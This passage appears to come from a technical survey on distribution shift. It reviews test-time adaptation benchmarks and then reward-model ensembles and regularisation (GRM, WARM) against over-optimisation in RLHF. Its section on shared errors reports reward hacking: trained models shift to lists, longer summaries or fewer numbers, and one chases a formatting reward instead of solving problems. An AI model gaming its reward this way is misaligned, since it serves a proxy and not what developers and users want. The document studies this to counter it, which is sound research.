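In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran 15 methods under the same conditions. In the table, ZERO takes a vote among the views of an image that the model classifies confidently, and ECALP compares each test image with earlier ones. The specialised datasets cover subjects such as flowers and aircraft, and the shifted sets are ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch. SigLIP is a model like CLIP with a different training loss.

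| Method | Views per image | Gradient step | CLIP, ten specialised sets | CLIP, four shifted sets | SigLIP, four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | no | 55.8% | 40.7% | 67.3% |
| TPT (2022) | 64 | yes | 57.8% | 43.8% | 68.2% |
| ZERO | 64 | no | 55.8% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| ECALP | 1 | no | 59.4% | 42.5% | not tested |

With CLIP, no method beat TPT by much more than one percentage point on the distribution-shifted test sets. Voting did at least as well as prompt tuning on these sets, so most of the benefit seems to come from using many views of each image. On the specialised test sets, ECALP was the most accurate of all the methods, using only one view per image. With SigLIP, six of the seven methods tested lowered accuracy on the specialised sets.

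Sheng and colleagues also measured calibration, OOD detection and stability, and found that when accuracy improved, these often got worse. Entropy minimisation may be partly responsible, since it raises confidence whether or not the prediction is right.

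## Ensembles and regularisation in reward models for language models

Using a reward model creates a distribution shift, unlike the shifts in the earlier sections, which came from outside the network, such as fog or a new hospital. A reward model is usually a language model whose text output has been replaced by a layer that gives each answer a single score. Developers train it on human preferences, then train a second language model to write answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As training raises the second model's scores, its answers become less like those in the preference data.

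### The preference loss and over-optimisation

Each training example contains a prompt x, an answer y_c that a person chose and an answer y_r that the person rejected. The reward model r minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The value of σ is the predicted probability that a person prefers y_c. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

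The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt x doesn't change it. This is a problem for an ensemble that uses its members' lowest score, because a member with generally low scores would always determine the result. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty on (r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r))², which keeps scores centred near zero.

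There are two common ways to use the scores. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning, usually with the PPO algorithm, changes the language model's weights to maximise the score minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start.

Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. If the scores of 32 equally good answers contain independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score overstates quality by about 2 points on average. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, for errors without heavy tails, the average overstatement after choosing among K answers is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the error. The bound excludes any constant error shared by all answers to a prompt,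 because it cannot change the choice.

The reward model also gets less accurate as the language model changes. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that the preference data would not have had at that point. The reward model picked the better answer in 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew during training.

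The result is reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers first improves and then falls. Human ratings are expensive, so most experiments measure true quality with a "gold" reward model. This is a larger network that labels the training pairs for smaller reward models and later scores the answers those models rated highly.

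### Averages, minimums and variance penalties

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models that shared a pretrained network and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways:

- the mean;
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the five scores;
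- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose the five members of an ensemble give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5. The first answer ranks higher by the mean, 2 to 1.5, because of one outlier. The second ranks higher by the worst case, 1.5 to 1. The second also ranks higher under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, because the first answer's variance of 4 reduces its score to 0, while the second's score stays at 1.5.

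In the main experiments, the reward models had 44 million parameters and the language model had 1.4 billion. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The researchers saw no over-optimisation when they used the ensemble's worst-case score or penalised variance, but they did when they used the mean score with noisy labels.

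With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which kept the language model so close to its starting point that the gold score was considerably lower. Larger reward models and more training data improved results further, so ensembling did more than compensate for small networks.

These experiments probably overstate how much ensembles help, because they simulate labelling errors with random flips. People also have systematic preferences, such as for long answers, which every member of an ensemble can learn to exaggerate.

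### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ID data, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

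Varying the pretraining seed across an ensemble helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed. On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles of five reward models raised this to 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% with different pretraining seeds. The mean was usually among the best ways to combine scores, and the minimum was generally worse, unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

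Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not stop some kinds of reward hacking:

- A model trained to be a helpful assistant came to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists.
- A model trained to summarise well doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages from the source.
- A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

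All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores could not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members disagree about close cases but extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

The formula for averaging correlated errors, given earlier for ensembles that share weights, shows how much this matters. Afrin and Shihab express it as an effective number of independent members,

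J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where J is the actual number and ρ the average correlation between their errors. They measured about 1.5 effective members in a panel of four. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an infinite panel would be worth only 1.8 independent members. The true figure may be somewhat better, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and they prove that noise in such a judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

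In another experiment, they used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, where they could check the answers exactly. On average, a single model chose a correct answer for about 7% of the problems, and choosing by the mean of all five scores raised this to 10%. A perfect judge would have chosen a correct answer for 37%. None of the more elaborate ways to combine the scores was clearly better than the mean.

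A variance penalty catches only the errors that differ between ensemble members. If every member overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer really were two points better.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models in the same way and found that they disagreed a lot. The scores for a single answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. Much of this variation came from some models giving generally higher scores than others, since the models agreed much better on the difference in score between two answers. Banerjee and colleagues prove that weighting changes to the language model by the uncertainty of the reward minimises the risk of making it worse, at least for small changes. But the proof assumes that the reward models' errors average out to zero,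 which rules out the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more general argument for ensembles. It proves that if a reward model is close to the true reward on the original language model's answers, the improvement from training on it carries over to the true reward. Averaging the scores of several reward models brings the result closer to the true reward, but only by removing errors the models do not share.

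More varied ensemble members may not be enough to prevent overoptimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four language models from different developers, including the model being trained. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the average judgement kept improving.

### What a reward ensemble costs

In RLHF, a reward ensemble adds computation only during training, because the language model runs without the reward model afterwards. Best-of-n sampling also requires extra computation when the model is used, since every ensemble member has to score every candidate answer to each query.

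The computational overhead of an ensemble depends on the size of its reward models. With a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, using five reward models instead of one increases the computation needed to generate and score an answer by about 12% if each reward model has 44 million parameters, and by a factor of 2.9 if each has 1.3 billion. These figures assume that computation is proportional to the number of parameters.

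*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ensemble designs. In the table, M is the number of weights in the shared language model, L is the number in an output layer and A is the number in a LoRA adapter. The last row describes weight averaging.

| Design with k members | Weights needed for scoring | Passes per answer | Training |
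|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(M + L) | k | k full runs |
| One body, several output layers | M + kL | 1 | one full run |
| One body, several LoRA adapters | M + kL + kA | up to k | one full run, then k adapters |
| Averaged weights | M + L | 1 | k full runs |

An ensemble of several output layers on one shared body takes by far the least computation of any ensemble. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three output layers on a shared body with three separate models of 1.3 billion parameters and found similar gold scores. The shared model took about a ninth of the training computation, because it needed one pass over the training data while the separate models needed three each.

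Zhang and colleagues worry that a shared body makes the members too alike, and their results favour adapters. With best-of-n sampling, three adapters did as well as three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models. After PPO, the language model scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, with adapters and 4.20 with several output layers, but the standard errors were 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also list 4.16 for separate models, but they report that these needed too much memory to run with PPO, so it is unclear what that score measures.

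*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. The procedure is much the same as DiWA's for image classifiers, except that some runs start from different checkpoints of the preceding fine-tuning stage. In comparisons judged by another language model, a language model trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed over-optimisation but did not raise peak quality.

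Weight averaging also did better than score averaging when both used two networks, the only size of score ensemble that Ramé and colleagues tested. They attribute this to weight averaging favouring features that most training runs learn. In a simplified two-layer model, a feature that a run learns with probability p is weighted by p in an ordinary ensemble and by p² in an averaged network. A feature learned in 90% of runs therefore counts 4.5 times as much as one learned in 20% in the ensemble, and about 20 times as much in the averaged network. Features that only a few runs learn often come from memorising wrong labels. With 25% of the labels flipped, the averaged network memorised fewer wrong labels than the ensemble, but its OOD accuracy was less than one percentage point higher.

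WARM cannot use the most helpful source of diversity, different pretraining seeds, because the resulting networks' weights are too far apart to average. It also produces only one score, so there is no variance to penalise. *UMM-RM* (2025) similarly merges the parallel subnetworks, or experts, of a single reward model.

### Keeping the text-generation head

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, improve a single reward model instead. Its new output layer starts from random weights, which can distort the pretrained features, as in other kinds of fine-tuning. Their generalizable reward model (GRM) therefore keeps the original text-generation head next to the new one. Both heads read the same hidden states, and training minimises

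(1 − α) · preference loss + α · text loss.

The version that worked best uses the text loss −log σ(β log π(y_c|x)), where π(y_c|x) is the probability the text head gives the chosen answer and β is a constant. This loss trains the hidden states to remain useful for writing good answers as well as scoring them. Two other versions also use the rejected answer, and one of them needs a second copy of the original model.

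The text head adds little computation. In Gemma 2B, the smaller of the two main models tested, it has about 524 million weights and needs about a quarter as much arithmetic as the rest of the network. Training uses it only on the chosen answers, so training takes roughly 13% more computation. Scoring doesn't use it. An ensemble of three reward models takes three times as much computation as a single model for both training and scoring.

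The next table shows the percentage of comparisons in which reward models based on Gemma 2B scored the preferred answer higher. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench column uses people's preferences between answers to MT-Bench questions. Both are OOD for these models. A margin loss trains the model to score the preferred answer above the other by a certain amount.

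| Reward model | 400,000 pairs: ID | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | 40,000 pairs: ID | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Margin loss | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

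With the larger training set, GRM scored 3 points higher than the ensemble on HHH-Alignment and about the same on MT-Bench. With a tenth of the data, it scored higher on both. Freezing the pretrained features completely gave the lowest in-distribution accuracy by far, so the network needs to adapt to the task.

RewardBench, a third OOD test, covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives average scores, and the 7B model is Mistral 7B.

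| Reward model | 2B, 400,000 pairs | 2B, 40,000 pairs | 7B, 400,000 pairs | 7B, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 64.5 | 76.3 | 68.2 |
| Margin loss | 70.2 | 66.1 | 74.5 | 62.8 |
| Label smoothing | 70.6 | 61.1 | 76.3 | 72.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 71.0 | 65.2 | 76.6 | 69.3 |
| GRM, linear output layer | 71.5 | 69.5 | 79.5 | 78.3 |
| GRM, nonlinear output layer | 70.8 | 66.8 | 77.6 | 78.4 |

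With the 2B model and plenty of data, the ensemble and GRM score almost the same, and GRM's output layer determines which is ahead. GRM's largest advantage, 9 points, is with the 7B model and little data. More than half of that advantage comes from the reasoning category, where GRM with a linear layer scored 82.5 and the ensemble scored 59.0. The ensemble's four category scores in that test average 67.9, not the reported 69.3, so the real gap may be over 10 points. Margin losses and label smoothing sometimes improved results and sometimes clearly worsened them, so adding a regulariser does not reliably help.

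GRM was also more robust to optimisation. In best-of-n sampling with 7B reward models and up to 405 answers, its gold score reached 1.5, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary reward model. With PPO, the gold scores of the baseline methods began to fall early in training, while GRM's kept rising. Ensembles helped, particularly when they used the lowest of their members' scores, but less than GRM did.

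The largest reward model that Yang and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters and scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an ordinary reward model with the same base model and training data. They did not test any model above 10 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the advantage holds at the size of current language models.

### Combining regularisation with an ensemble

The regularised network was compared with an ensemble of unregularised networks, as in the RegMixup evaluation. The evaluation lacks a comparison with an ensemble whose members all keep the text head.

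Dai and colleagues come closest to it. Their reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, have a text head and a loss much like GRM's, and the members of their ensembles apparently do too. Over-optimisation still occurred with ensembles of four, using either the minimum or the variance penalty, and with ordinary PPO using one such reward model. This suggests that GRM's resistance to over-optimisation has limits, and that adding members does not remove them. But the study did not include an unregularised ensemble, so it does not show how much the text head contributed.

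Their own method uses the text head as an OOD detector. The head estimates which tokens could appear next in the preference data, and PPO assigns the lowest possible value to all other tokens. Scores then kept rising for all three sizes of reward model, though these scores again came from a gold reward model. The method adds almost no computation, but it does not help if the prompt itself is unlike the preference data.

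Another option is to regularise the language model's own training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a gradient penalty in place of the KL penalty. Without regularisation, a 500-million-parameter model optimised mainly for a formatting reward and solved fewer mathematics problems. The gradient penalty prevented this. With the most accurate reward model, however, periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference model worked slightly better than the gradient penalty.

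It is hard to predict how much an ensemble of GRMs would improve on a single one. The text loss should make each member more accurate, but it also keeps all of them close to the same pretrained features, which could make their remaining errors more alike. Using members with different pretraining seeds might avoid this, but would require several pretraining runs.
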